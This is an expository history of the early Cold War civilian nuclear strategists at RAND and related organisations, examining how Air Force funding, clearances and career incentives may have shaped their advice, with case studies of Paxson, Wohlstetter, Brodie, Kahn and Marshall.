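# Who Paid the Nuclear Strategists? Funding, Careers and Expert Advice in the Early Cold War

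## Who were the civilian nuclear strategists, and who paid them?

Nuclear strategy is the study of how a state should build, base, target and possibly use its nuclear weapons. In the United States, civilians did much of this work between 1946 and the mid-1960s. They were mathematicians, physicists, engineers, economists and some political scientists, and most were paid by private organisations that depended on military contracts. The best known of these organisations, the RAND Corporation of Santa Monica, California, got most of its money from the United States Air Force until 1962 (Hounshell 1997, *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*).

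The Air Force also owned the bombers, and later the land-based missiles, whose value RAND assessed. RAND's advisers therefore had a motive to find that the country needed a strong Air Force. That does not prove that any of them acted on it, and the country may have needed a strong Air Force anyway. Any test of whether pay influenced the strategists' advice has to start with what they were trying to decide, who hired them and on what terms.

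### What there was to decide

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American planners had to decide how many nuclear weapons to buy and of what kind, where to keep them, what to aim them at, and when a president should order their use. The generals who had bombed Germany and Japan knew how to get bombers to their targets, but like everyone else, they had no experience of a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons and which might be over in hours. This gave people who specialized in calculation a chance to influence these decisions.

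Most of the argument was about deterrence, which means keeping an adversary from attacking by threatening a punishment that would outweigh any gain from the attack. In the 1950s, for example, American leaders warned that the United States might respond to a Soviet invasion of western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

A threat to retaliate depends on the forces that would survive an attack. Suppose a country keeps a hundred bombers on five airfields, and one bomb is enough to wreck an airfield. Five bombs could then disarm it, so an enemy who expects war anyway has a reason to strike first. If the country spreads the same bombers over fifty airfields, or puts missiles in submarines, enough may survive to hit back. Strategists called the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. *Our History*, RAND's account of itself, gives a prominent place to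 the corporation's work on bombers that could survive a surprise attack and respond.

Targeting was more divisive. Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, for example at Soviet bomber fields instead of Moscow and Leningrad. It offers some hope of limiting the damage to one's own cities, but it needs a large arsenal, since every new Soviet base is another target. Supporters of finite (or minimum) deterrence thought a limited force was enough, provided it could survive an attack and then destroy cities. If a few dozen missiles in submarines can do that, they can still do it after the Soviet Union has doubled its bomber fleet. Counterforce called for many bombers and missiles, which suited the Air Force, while the Navy could carry a finite deterrent at sea for much less money.

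The strategists compared such options using systems analysis, which assesses whole future weapon systems by cost and effectiveness, under stated objectives and assumptions. The answer can change with the objective, as an invented example shows. A fixed sum buys either 100 bombers parked in the open, of which 20 would survive a surprise attack, or 70 bombers with shelters, of which 49 would survive. An analyst would prefer the first force if the objective were to have the most aircraft ready in peacetime, but the second if it were to have the most left to retaliate.

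RAND's analysts knew this difficulty well and, according to Hounshell, called it the "specification problem". They had to work out what they were maximising, what they ought to maximise, and whether anyone could find an optimum for something as uncertain as global nuclear war. The method had grown out of wartime operations research, in which scientists studied how forces performed in the field and suggested improvements, as they had in the hunt for German submarines. It also drew on a wartime chart that engineers at the Douglas Aircraft Company used to rank alternative designs. Both practices dealt with fixed conditions, and RAND's mathematicians set out to handle systems that changed over time. In their first large effort, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, they studied the strategic bombing of the Soviet Union and made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs.

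RAND made a respectable case for working this way in a talk to the Air Force in about 1955. It explained that a bombing or air defence problem involved several fields of technology, logistics, economics and politics, on the enemy's side as well as one's own. No one was expert in all of these, so no single person's intuition deserved trust, and a mixed team working within a common framework could "perhaps do better". This modest claim leaves open who chooses the objective, and a paying client could have the most influence through that choice, without changing any numbers.

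### How Project RAND began

RAND started as an arrangement that suited a military service, an aircraft company and a number of scientists, each for their own reasons.

The service was the Army Air Forces, which became the independent Air Force in 1947. Its commander, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, believed that science had done much to win the war and feared that the scientists would now return to their universities. In November 1944 he had written to the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to ask how the airmen could keep the help of universities and industry after the war. On 1 October 1945 the planners met to decide how to organize the project. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a background paper for Congress, they decided largely by elimination. They thought that civil service pay and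 personnel rules would not attract first-rate people, that scientists would be hard to recruit if officers ran the project directly, and that a university would probably not want such secret work. They also thought the project needed an existing firm around it to start well.

The firm was Douglas. Its founder, Donald Douglas, took part in the planning with the company's chief engineer, Arthur Raymond, and with Franklin Collbohm, the engineer who would run RAND until 1967. They had worked with Arnold's staff during the war on making B-29 bombing raids more effective, and one of Arnold's sons had married Donald Douglas's daughter. Business must have counted too. The government had cancelled huge numbers of military aircraft orders when Japan surrendered, and a study contract kept some engineers at work and the company close to its largest customer. It is harder to establish how much this mattered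 to the company's directors. The contract was small compared with a bomber order, and within two years Douglas wanted to be rid of it.

The scientists got a civilian workplace, better pay than the government could offer, and some distance from the Pentagon. The Air Force wanted the group far from Washington so that staff officers would not interrupt it with routine requests.

On 2 March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave Douglas a letter contract for $10 million, to cover four years. The task was loosely defined for so large a sum. Douglas was to study "the broad subject of intercontinental warfare, other than surface" and to recommend preferred techniques and instruments for it. The wording came from the office of Major General Curtis LeMay, then the head of Air Force research and later the commander of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the nuclear bombers. "Other than surface"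 excluded armies and ships, but the staff could study almost anything else. The first report, finished in May 1946 to a three-week deadline, was a design for an artificial satellite. Others dealt with nuclear propulsion for aircraft, titanium, and the damage that atomic bombs would do.

In the talk of about 1955, the RAND speaker called "preferred" the key word in the contract and explained, as an economist would, that the preferred weapon is the one that does a given job most cheaply or gives the most capability for a given sum. The purpose of the project was therefore to help the Air Force get the most out of its appropriations. This was a sensible aim, and it could lead to unwelcome advice about a favourite aircraft, but it did not oblige anyone to ask whether some of the money would do more good in the Navy.

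The same speaker gave two reasons why strategic bombing came first on the research programme. Bombing was the Air Force's most important problem at the time, with decisions on development and purchase pending. RAND had also taken many of its first staff from aircraft makers, and "we thought we knew something about airplanes." Either the client's needs or the staff's habits could have produced the same list of topics. The Air Force need not have given any instructions to influence the choice of subjects, because selection, the choice by sponsors and employers of people and questions that already suit them, would have been enough.

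### Why RAND left Douglas

RAND advised the Air Force on future aircraft from inside Douglas, an aircraft company, and by 1948 everyone involved had a reason to end the arrangement. The founders had expected some trouble with other manufacturers, so they gave the project an advisory council of executives from several of them. RAND also passed some of its work to Boeing and Northrop, but the other companies remained suspicious. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Douglas's managers felt that the government was withholding contracts the company would otherwise have won, because it was anxious to look even-handed. Hounshell notes that RAND's researchers disliked working in a firm whose business was selling products.

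RAND separated from Douglas in steps. In May 1947 the staff moved into separate offices in Santa Monica. The chief of staff of the Air Force approved a nonprofit corporation in February 1948, and the RAND Corporation was incorporated on 14 May 1948. The project's contract passed from Douglas to the new corporation on 1 November, according to the chronology in INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, or on 4 November, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. RAND then had about 300 employees.

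RAND was a new corporation with one customer and needed working capital, much of which came through the Ford Foundation. Accounts differ on whether the foundation lent or gave the money, and on when, but the better evidence is for a loan in 1948. Hounshell, who drew on research in RAND's papers, describes a large interest-free loan and a pledge that made commercial banks willing to lend. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, describes the same two transactions. In 1952 Ford expanded the loan so that RAND could move into new subjects. Writers who speak of a grant, or who date the Ford money to 1952, have probably confused the founding with this later expansion. The amount is less certain. The association in one place gives $1 million as the combined capital from the loan and the bank guarantee, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* puts the loan alone at $1 million.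 Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who later headed the foundation, was one of the people who connected the two institutions. In an oral history interview, Columbia University's *Frank Stanton*, RAND's former chairman counts Gaither among the men who started RAND.

Independence from Douglas removed a conflict of interest. RAND now had no shareholders and no aircraft to sell, and a board of trustees drawn from industry, public affairs and the sciences set its policy. Manufacturers could show it their plans with less fear of helping a competitor. Its founders wrote in the articles of incorporation that it would work "for the public welfare and security of the United States of America." RAND became the model for what later writers called the nonprofit advisory corporation, a private organisation without shareholders that lives mainly on government research contracts.

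The new form did much less to reduce RAND's other dependence, on the Air Force, which remained its main client. RAND also did a little work for the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the nuclear weapons, and spent a small part of its contract earnings on its own research. In *Early RAND* (Digby 2001), James Digby's collection of former colleagues' memories, Ed Barlow, who joined in December 1948, recalls Collbohm's view that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to finish or what to conclude. But Collbohm also believed that RAND should have only one client, and that the Air Force should be able to trust it to serve the Air Force's mission alone. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else. Collbohm replied that he was free to do so, but there would be no money to pay him.

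Barlow also remembered an understanding that staff would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. This does not quite match the talk of about 1955, in which RAND assured its audience that the Army, the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission could also get its results through an approved distribution list. Barlow may have meant informal discussion and advocacy, which staff could have kept within the Air Force even while RAND's reports went to others.

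On paper, RAND had great freedom to choose its work. *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, in Invention & Technology, recounts that Arnold ensured RAND could start its own studies and decline Air Force proposals that did not fit its staff's strengths. In practice, RAND could not always refuse. When the Air Force asked in the early 1950s for a research programme on logistics, RAND's managers answered that they had almost no competence in the field and recommended somebody else. The Air Force pressed them, and they set up the programme. Such disagreements were uncommon. At about the same time, the Air Staff listed long-range problems that it thought suitable for RAND, and RAND was already studying or had scheduled at least four in five of them. A RAND speaker offered this as proof that the organisation understood its client. It is equally good evidence that the Air Force needed to apply little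 pressure because RAND's staff shared its view of what mattered.

### The other employers

RAND was the most famous of several employers of strategists. By 1950 each of the three services had its own civilian analysis group, and others followed during the decade. The table lists the main ones. Most of its figures come from the Office of Technology Assessment. Those for the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) come from *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1980), a history prepared inside the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which had been WSEG's contractor.

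| Organisation | Sponsor | Years | Main work | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Air Force | Project from 1946, corporation from 1948 | Bombing, air defence, missiles, Soviet studies | $10 million first contract; about 300 staff in 1948 |
| Operations Evaluation Group | Navy, through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 1945–62 | Fleet operations and weapons | About 25 scientists and $300,000 in 1945; 56 scientists and $1.6 million in 1962 |
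| Naval Warfare Analysis Group | Navy, through MIT | 1956–62 | Long-range naval planning | Grew from 2 staff to 14; about $230,000 a year in 1960–61 |
| Institute of Naval Studies | Navy, through IDA at first | From 1959 | Long-range studies | 43 scientists and $1.5 million in 1962 |
| Operations Research Office | Army, through Johns Hopkins University | 1948–61 | Land warfare, with field teams in Korea | 220 staff in 1952 |
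| WSEG | Joint Chiefs of Staff and Secretary of Defense | 1948–76 | Comparing weapons across the services | About 50 professionals up to 1955 |
| IDA | Office of the Secretary of Defense | From 1956 | Civilian analysts for WSEG, later wider technical studies | No early figures |
| Analytic Services (ANSER) | Air Force | From 1958 | Cost and effectiveness studies for Air Staff planners | About 40 professionals |
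| Hudson Institute | Federal contracts | From 1961 | Nuclear war, civil defence, long-range forecasting | No early figures |
| University centres, such as Princeton's Center of International Studies | Largely foundations | Princeton's from 1951 | Books and theory on war and foreign policy | No comparable figures |
| Company planning staffs, such as General Electric's TEMPO | Parent company and military contracts | 1950s onwards | Future weapons and needs | No comparable figures |

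The services wanted different things from their analysts and paid on different scales. RAND's first contract averaged $2.5 million a year over four years, about eight times what the Navy was spending on its Operations Evaluation Group in 1945. The Navy's group had grown out of the wartime campaign against submarines and continued to work closely with the fleet. When the Navy wanted its own equivalent of RAND in the 1950s, it at first made do with the Naval Warfare Analysis Group, a handful of people in the Pentagon.

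The Army copied RAND's outward form for its Operations Research Office, but had a somewhat different purpose. Many of the office's researchers meant to explore all aspects of warfare, whereas the Army was mainly interested in logistics and supply, and the relationship was uneasy from the start. The Army gave the contract to Johns Hopkins because it hoped that a university's name would attract good researchers and give them some independence. The staff worked in Washington and later in suburban Maryland, and had little to do with the campus. Similarly, MIT administered the contracts for its groups in the table, but the Navy funded them.

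WSEG was the one early attempt to make analysts independent of the quarrels between the services. James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, founded it in December 1948 to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, "rigorous, unprejudiced, and independent" evaluations of weapons. (The Office of Technology Assessment dates its founding to 1947, but WSEG's charter is dated 11 December 1948.) Half of its professionals were officers from all the services, and half were civilians on the government payroll. A three-star officer directed it, and a senior scientist ran its research. It produced 15 reports in its first seven years and briefed the President directly on at least one of them, an evaluation of the plans for strategic bombing.

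WSEG's troubles partly explain why the nonprofit form spread. It found it hard to attract qualified civilians on civil service terms, relied on borrowed staff and temporary consultants, and fell badly behind with its work. IDA has an obvious interest in this story, since it was created to solve the problem, as a private nonprofit corporation that supplied the civilian analysts from 1956. But Arnold's planners had predicted the same difficulty in 1945, which makes the account easier to believe. Apart from any wish to buy friendly advice, the government had a practical reason to contract privately, because its own pay scales would not attract the skilled people it wanted.

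Analysis groups inside companies kept facing the conflicts of interest that RAND had met at Douglas. In 1957 the Air Force hired Melpar, a manufacturer of military test equipment, to support its development planners. Melpar had bought a small engineering consultancy and promised to keep the analysts apart from the rest of the firm, but other companies and part of the Air Force objected. RAND declined to take the work over and helped to set up ANSER as a separate nonprofit in July 1958. Such cases led Congress to look harder at contractors' conflicts of interest. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress had also grown wary of supporting the nonprofits by the early 1960s, and Representative Chester Holifield investigated the arrangement between WSEG and IDA, under which one person directed research for the government group and also headed the contractor's division that served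 it.

The university centres came closest to offering an alternative source of income. Scholars who had left Yale in 1951, after its president objected to research so close to policy, founded Princeton's centre, and the Rockefeller Foundation supported their move. In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation paid for an arms control study group of Harvard and MIT professors. These scholars did not depend on an armed service for their salaries, but several of the best-known strategists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, moved between a university and RAND.

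The field was small. By 1962 there were 66 federal research centres of all kinds, 43 of them under the Department of Defense, and most were laboratories or engineering organisations. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, long-range and strategic planners never made up more than 1 percent of the centres' staff. A strategist who fell out with one employer had few others to turn to, and most of those ultimately got their money from the same source. Herman Kahn, a physicist and RAND's most notorious writer on nuclear war, left when he came to think that the corporation was becoming a captive of its client. In 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute, which also depended on government contracts.

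## How did a strategist make a career, and what was rewarded?

Strategists had so few possible employers that they had good reason to notice what their own rewarded. In February 1960 Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had led RAND's best-known study of bomber bases, sent its management committee a memorandum titled "RAND's continuing program of broad policy study: Problems and incentives". Hounshell, who used RAND's archives, quotes from the memorandum only a line of the Air Force contract, which promised "independent objective analyses". The title suggests that Wohlstetter saw some tension between that promise and RAND's incentives, but it is weak evidence of what troubled him.

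Interviews with former RAND staff provide more evidence. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015) follows the career of Andrew Marshall, a statistician who spent 23 years at RAND, and relies heavily on interviews with him. The National Air and Space Museum interviewed other RAND veterans between 1985 and 1990, and its index, *The RAND History Project Interviews*, lists the topics covered. The interviewees were looking back thirty or forty years on careers that had mostly gone well, so they probably remembered the attractions of the work better than its pressures.

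### Pay and working conditions

Collbohm offered high pay to the people he wanted at RAND. When Marshall left the University of Chicago in January 1949 with a master's degree in economics, RAND offered him 50 percent more than his only other prospective employer. Staff travelled first class, and managers paid them double for vacation days so that they would take leave and not burn out. Marshall had worked in a Detroit factory during the war, and his friend Herman Kahn's mother had twice applied for public assistance. According to Schutte, the two men often marvelled at having money to spend, and spent a good deal of it in California's best restaurants.

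Marshall's two offers fit the belief of Arnold's planners that government pay scales were too low, but they are too few to show how RAND's salaries compared with those of the civil service. RAND could also offer academics interesting work as well as money. The mathematician Richard Bellman gave up a tenured post at Stanford in 1952 because a couple of summers at RAND had shown him problems that he found more exciting. Offers also went the other way, as when Harvard made one to David Novick, the economist who set up RAND's cost analysis department.

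Well-paid analysts have a reason to keep their jobs, but they can't tell from their pay which conclusions would put those jobs at risk. This was harder to work out at RAND than at a company with a product to sell, because RAND's analysts largely chose their own research. The client could still put questions to them. In the spring of 1952 Charles Hitch, the head of the economics department, visited the American air forces in Europe, where the chief of intelligence, General Millard Lewis, gave him a list of topics that needed RAND's attention. One was strategic warning, the detection of signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. Hitch assigned it to Marshall and a young engineer, James Digby, when he returned.

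### Clearances and access

Hardly anyone could do this work without a security clearance, the government's permission to see secret information. A strategist who lost his clearance would have lost most of his usefulness to RAND, however good his mathematics was. Bellman had severe trouble keeping his, and some of his colleagues shunned him during that time. Hounshell could not tell from Bellman's autobiography whether they thought he was a communist or disliked him for giving the FBI the names of communists he had known at Princeton. Bellman kept his clearance in the end and stayed at RAND for thirteen years.

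There was also a hierarchy among people with clearances. RAND's physicists worked behind what the staff called the glass curtain, and a colleague needed a special clearance for nuclear secrets to join them. Marshall had one, and late in 1951 Kahn could tell him in confidence that scientists were close to a workable hydrogen bomb. Access to communications intelligence, which comes from intercepted signals, was harder to get. The Air Force refused it to Marshall and Digby for their study of warning, which weakened the study. By the mid-1950s Marshall was one of a few people at RAND who could read such material, in a secure office at an air base 80 miles from Santa Monica.

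Marshall could not tell his colleagues what he had read. In 1954 three of RAND's social scientists used distances, terrain and weather to try to work out where the Soviet Union would base its bombers, and concluded that western Siberia was best. Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, thought this was the wrong method. They could only ask why the Americans had put their own bases where they had. The answer had much to do with the short range of aircraft in the 1920s. Most of their colleagues were not persuaded. Shortly after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the economist Alain Enthoven, who had recently left RAND, stopped Marshall in a parking lot and said, "Now I understand what you and Loftus were talking about."

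The government could influence a study without anyone asking for a different answer, because it granted or refused the clearances that determined which facts an analyst could use. Clearances also gave the analysts who received them standing. From 1956 Marshall and Loftus projected Soviet forces for the rest of RAND and began to advise the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They now had that standing to lose as well as a salary, and most of their colleagues could not check their evidence.

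Personal access to the Air Force's leaders was another attraction. Frank Stanton, RAND's former chairman, said in an interview for Columbia University that without "top side attention" RAND could not have got its output considered, let alone carried out. Secretaries of the Air Force and chiefs of staff visited Santa Monica, and some of the service's brightest officers lived there for a time and took part in the studies. These contacts made the advice more practical, and also meant that analysts were judging the plans of people they knew and might need again.

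Stanton, RAND's chairman, expected trouble despite the friendship. He thought that in any group of very bright people "somebody's going to do something that's going to offend the military". He therefore wanted enough money in the bank to run RAND for a year if the government cut off its funding, as he recalled elsewhere in the Columbia interview. He was talking about the later 1960s, when RAND had already been advising the Air Force for some twenty years.

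### Briefings, review and publication

RAND printed many reports, but its analysts often reached decision-makers through briefings, which were spoken presentations to officers or officials. In early 1952 Hitch, the political scientist Bernard Brodie and the physicist Ernst Plesset studied what hydrogen bombs would do to strategy. They presented preliminary findings in March, and President Truman had heard the results by the time RAND released the written report, classified Top Secret, in July. Schutte names Larry Henderson, RAND's vice president in Washington, as the man who briefed Truman, while the index to Novick's interview lists Novick as briefing the Air Staff, the Secretary of Defense and the President on the bomb's effects. Both men may have been present when Truman was briefed.

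Briefings favoured people who spoke well and could end with something for the audience to decide. An analyst who honestly concluded that everything depended on the assumptions was at a disadvantage, and perhaps questions that tended to produce such answers were too. But analysts could also use briefings to criticise. In the late 1950s the economist Burton Klein and his colleagues prepared two versions of a talk telling the Air Force that it planned its weapons development in far too much detail, a project Collbohm had encouraged. Klein then made the same case to the general public in *Fortune*.

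Colleagues reviewed RAND studies before they were released. RAND's writers tried out arguments in an informal series of internal papers, and some of the exchanges were sharp. "The Next Ten Years", by Brodie, Hitch and Marshall, examined at length where nuclear weapons were heading. Loftus replied with "Ten Minutes on the Next Ten Years", which questioned their grasp of the Soviet Union. This kind of review could catch mistakes that a sponsor would have liked, but it could also make people more cautious. In 1958 Kahn circulated "Why shelters?", which argued for protecting missile silos and bomber hangars against blast. RAND issued the paper even though, as Hounshell reads Kahn's preface, Henderson was unhappy that it had gone to people outside the Air Force and another researcher, George Clement, thought it on the whole "undesirable".

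RAND's staff also expected a certain style of argument. In a 1959 study, Marshall and the sociologist Herbert Goldhamer compared strategies for deterring and for fighting a nuclear war. They had no research-based estimates, so they put hypothetical numbers into a mathematical model, and admitted it. Schutte thinks that Marshall used game theory, despite his doubts about it, to make the argument palatable to the other strategists. By the mid-1950s most analysts in Santa Monica had a low opinion of the political scientists, who worked mainly in Washington and had not taken part in many of the large studies.

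Publishing brought rewards from outside RAND. RAND let its people publish a large part of their unclassified work, and its departments followed university disciplines, which made it easier to move between RAND and the universities. By 1962 Bellman had written about 250 papers and published most of them. In the summer of 1949 Kenneth Arrow wrote a RAND memorandum that became his Columbia dissertation and then a famous book, and was later part of the case for his Nobel Prize in economics. Several of RAND's specialists on Soviet politics published books and went on to posts at Princeton, Cornell and Johns Hopkins.

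Researchers who published could find work elsewhere, so they were freer to annoy the Air Force. Strategists had less of this freedom than mathematicians, because much of their best work was secret and universities could not read it. Around 1960 some of them got around this by writing for the public. Brodie published *Strategy in the Missile Age*, Wohlstetter the article "The Delicate Balance of Terror", and Kahn *On Thermonuclear War*. RAND had issued parts of Kahn's book as research papers, but the book was not an official RAND product.

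### Consulting and jobs in government

Strategists often entered the field through consulting. Arrow and Bellman both first came to RAND as summer visitors, and Brodie advised the Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, before joining RAND's staff in August 1951. These arrangements let each side try out the other before committing. Consulting could also lead from RAND into government. Marshall advised the CIA and the Bureau of the Budget while he was at RAND, then worked half-time for the National Security Council for 28 months before the government hired him outright in 1972. Fees must have mattered to some consultants, but it is unclear how much they earned, and the contacts may have mattered more.

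Until 1961 a strategist could hope to advise the people who ran the Pentagon, but had little hope of becoming one of them. That year Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, appointed Hitch as his comptroller, in charge of the defence budget. McNamara had never met Hitch but admired *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, which Hitch had written with his RAND colleague Roland McKean. Hitch put Enthoven, who was 30, in charge of a new office for weapons systems analysis. American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right* describes Enthoven as one of the country's most controversial intellectuals in military affairs at the time. Another RAND economist, Henry Rowen, became a deputy assistant secretary for international security. Hitch added 31 posts to a staff of 200 and immediately planned to give RAND its own contracts from the Office of the Secretary of Defense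 (OSD), the civilian staff above the services.

Their main reform was program budgeting. Earlier secretaries had given each service a share of the money to divide itself. Hitch's system projected spending five years ahead and grouped it by purpose, so that the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines came under one heading. In March 1961 he proposed to start with the nuclear forces and take a year over it. McNamara told him to cover the whole defence programme in less time.

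RAND's economists had first developed these methods for the Air Force, which rejected them, as Hounshell notes. An analyst who cared only about pleasing the sponsor would have dropped the idea in the 1950s. Those who persisted were running the Pentagon's finances by 1961, and the Air Force came to see their cost-cutting as a kind of treason.

This reward can hardly explain what Hitch wrote in the 1950s, since he could not have known that McNamara would be appointed or would read him. A few analysts may have hoped for it from late 1959, when they quietly began supplying John Kennedy's presidential campaign with ideas and draft speeches. After 1961 everyone at RAND could see that OSD hired people who thought like economists. Li (2016), who used the personal papers of the strategist William Kaufmann, argues that the strategists gained intellectual autonomy within the military establishment with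 McNamara's support. They were certainly freer from the services, but they now had to please McNamara.

### Five careers

Wohlstetter came closest to the RAND ideal, but RAND forced him out in 1963. His bomber-basing study had made his name inside the Air Force, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror" had made him known outside it. In May 1959 *Life* magazine ran an admiring article on RAND with a full-page photograph of Wohlstetter in a chair in his fashionable den, with four colleagues on the floor around him. Schutte blames his dismissal on a long feud with Brodie, but Collbohm was also siding with the Air Force at the time while many of the strategists sided with McNamara's office, and this split may also have contributed. Wohlstetter became a professor at the University of Chicago and remained influential for decades.

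Brodie started with the greatest reputation. In 1946 he edited *The Absolute Weapon*, which many regarded as the first serious book on nuclear strategy, and he was already advising the Air Force's most senior officer when he came to RAND. He had an early success with the hydrogen-bomb study, which went to the President. But he belonged to the department that RAND's analysts respected least, quarrelled with one of the organization's most powerful figures, and did not get a post under McNamara. He left for the University of California at Los Angeles in 1966 and later criticized his old colleagues' methods.

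His academic field does not seem enough to explain this. The best posts of 1961 went to economists, but Kaufmann was also a political scientist, and he came to RAND from Princeton only in 1956. He worked out a version of counterforce that would spare Soviet cities, at least at first, and briefed McNamara on it in early 1961. He then combined a professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with advising successive secretaries of defense. His papers include an April 1980 draft of a speech called "Choices for the 1980's". Kaufmann had brought a new secretary a usable idea when the secretary was looking for one. The idea also suited the Air Force, as any form of counterforce did, but that is not evidence that Kaufmann adopted it for that reason.

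Kahn built his career on mathematics and lecturing. He came to RAND as a physicist and made his name with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an uncertain result by running a calculation many times with random inputs. He learned a great deal about the effects of nuclear weapons through this work, and used that knowledge to argue that a country could survive a nuclear war and should prepare to. In 1959 he gave twelve hours of lectures at Princeton. The resulting book sold 30,000 copies, by the Hudson Institute's account, and caused a sensation.

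The same gifts made Kahn hard for RAND to keep, because RAND wanted to control who heard its advice. He felt frustrated and blocked there, and collected donations to start the Hudson Institute. Schutte says he left RAND in 1962, but the institute was founded in 1961, so he may have moved gradually. His fame let him raise money, which few strategists could have done, and at the institute he could choose his own subjects, as far as government contracts allowed.

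Marshall, by contrast, was almost unknown to the public. He was one of the men on the floor in the *Life* photograph, but the magazine did not name him. He had no doctorate and wrote mostly for readers with clearances. He still moved into a management job at RAND within about three years, served on the staff of a presidential study of civil defence in 1957, and advised the CIA for years. In 1973 he became director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength, and he stayed for four decades. He got the job through access, discretion and many friends, including James Schlesinger, whose work he had supervised in the summer of 1962 and who was Secretary of Defense when Marshall was appointed.

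Three of the five ran into trouble at RAND, but there is no good evidence that the Air Force punished any of them for his conclusions. A personal feud, a department's low standing and Kahn's temperament explain much of the trouble. The two with the smoothest careers were advisers to officials first and public figures second, though with so few cases that may be a coincidence.

### Conclusions, questions and selection

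Rewards could have affected the strategists' advice in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

An analyst might change a conclusion to gain something or avoid a loss. Showing this would require evidence that a report's conclusion changed between draft and final version after a sponsor complained, or a change of mind that only the reward explains. Marshall did change his mind on a matter that concerned the Air Force. In "The Next Ten Years", written in about 1954, he and his co-authors doubted that counterforce was feasible, because it would require destroying nearly every Soviet long-range bomber and American intelligence could not find them all. In 1959 he and Goldhamer recommended a strategy that included attacks on Soviet forces.

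The evidence Marshall saw seems to explain his change of view better than any reward for moving towards his client's position. In the intervening years he had worked with Loftus and the secret intelligence, and had come to think that the Soviet bomber force was easier to find and hit than his colleagues believed. His new view also did not match what the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had wanted. Loftus had left the Air Force in 1954, exhausted, after failing to persuade SAC to take targets of this kind seriously. However, the evidence for this explanation comes largely from Marshall himself, and he had seen the intelligence only because the government let him.

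Rewards might instead change which questions people asked. This requires no dishonesty, and the evidence for it is clearer. Hitch gave Marshall the problem of strategic warning because a general had asked for it, but nobody told Marshall what to find. Analysts who wanted to be heard had good reason to choose problems that led to briefings and to put them in numbers. Topics that the Air Force had no use for, or that mathematics could not handle, would then get less attention, even if every finished study was sound. Self-censorship, avoiding a question for fear of the consequences, would have the same result and leave almost no trace in the files.

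Selection works through hiring, clearances and departures. Suppose 100 young analysts apply for jobs, and half of them think the country needs more bombers. If the employer hires 30 from that half and 10 from the other, three quarters of the new staff will want more bombers, without anyone having changed their mind. RAND found many of its people through friends and former teachers. Marshall got his job because Goldhamer needed a statistician and one of Marshall's professors recommended him. Such networks tend to bring in people who resemble those already there.

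People could also take themselves out of the work. James Lipp, the head of RAND's missile division, at first belonged to the group that studied the hydrogen bomb. The early results horrified him and he dropped out, so the report that reached Truman was the work of those who could bear to continue. But selection did not always favour the sponsor's views. Loftus lost an argument inside the Air Force, then moved to RAND and continued it there.

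The five careers are least useful for judging how strategists were selected. All five men passed the security checks, got the jobs and became well known, so their careers cannot show what happened to people who did not. Their biographies might read the same whether RAND had turned away every candidate who doubted the value of strategic bombing or none of them.

Evidence from a wider group of strategists helps only in part. Licklider (1971) surveyed the profession in *The Private Nuclear Strategists*, which provides a useful check on stories about its best-known members. But a survey of strategists omits people who never became strategists, such as a physicist who failed to get a clearance in 1950 and went to teach in a college, or an economist who heard about the work and never applied. Finding them would take lists of rejected applicants, records of refused clearances, and letters from people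 who declined an offer or resigned. Another approach is to compare analysts who worked on similar questions for different sponsors.

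## Could analysts tell the Air Force what it did not want to hear?

Two of RAND's best-known studies are a fair test of the charge that paid analysts told the client what it wanted to hear. The Air Force paid for both and had firm views on their subjects. Edwin Paxson's team finished an analysis of strategic bombing in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, and most of the officers who heard its conclusion disliked it. Between 1951 and 1954 Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues studied bomber bases and told the Air Force that its war plan would leave most of its bombers damaged on the ground.

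Two such cases refute the claim that RAND always flattered the Air Force. They cannot show how often it did so, because they are famous partly for the trouble they caused.

### Paxson's cheap bomber

Collbohm put Paxson in charge of the bombing study in 1947. The Air Force was then looking for a successor to its propeller-driven bombers, and it settled on the B-52, a very large long-range jet. Paxson's report was still classified when Szalai wrote *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (2014), so he pieced the story together from Air Force files, interviews and earlier histories.

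The final version of the problem fixed the amount of fissile material (uranium or plutonium) for the bombs and the budget for buying and running a bomber force over four years. Paxson's team had to find the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in the first atomic strike on the Soviet Union. For each possible force, they needed to know how many aircraft the money would buy, how many would get past the Soviet defences, and how much their bombs would destroy. Different aircraft, bombs and ways of flying the mission produced the 400,000 combinations.

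The winner was a cheap turboprop, an aircraft with propellers driven by gas turbines. It weighed 170,000 pounds and cruised at 400 knots and 47,500 feet. The B-52 weighed nearly twice as much and cost more. Paxson wanted large numbers of the cheaper bombers, flying in groups of ten and arriving together to overwhelm Soviet defences. He had already warned the Air Force in 1947 that it might do better to buy more of an existing type and put off building a new one. He revised the study several times over the next two years. According to Szalai, he was keeping up with changes in technology and did not try to bring his answer closer to the Air Force's.

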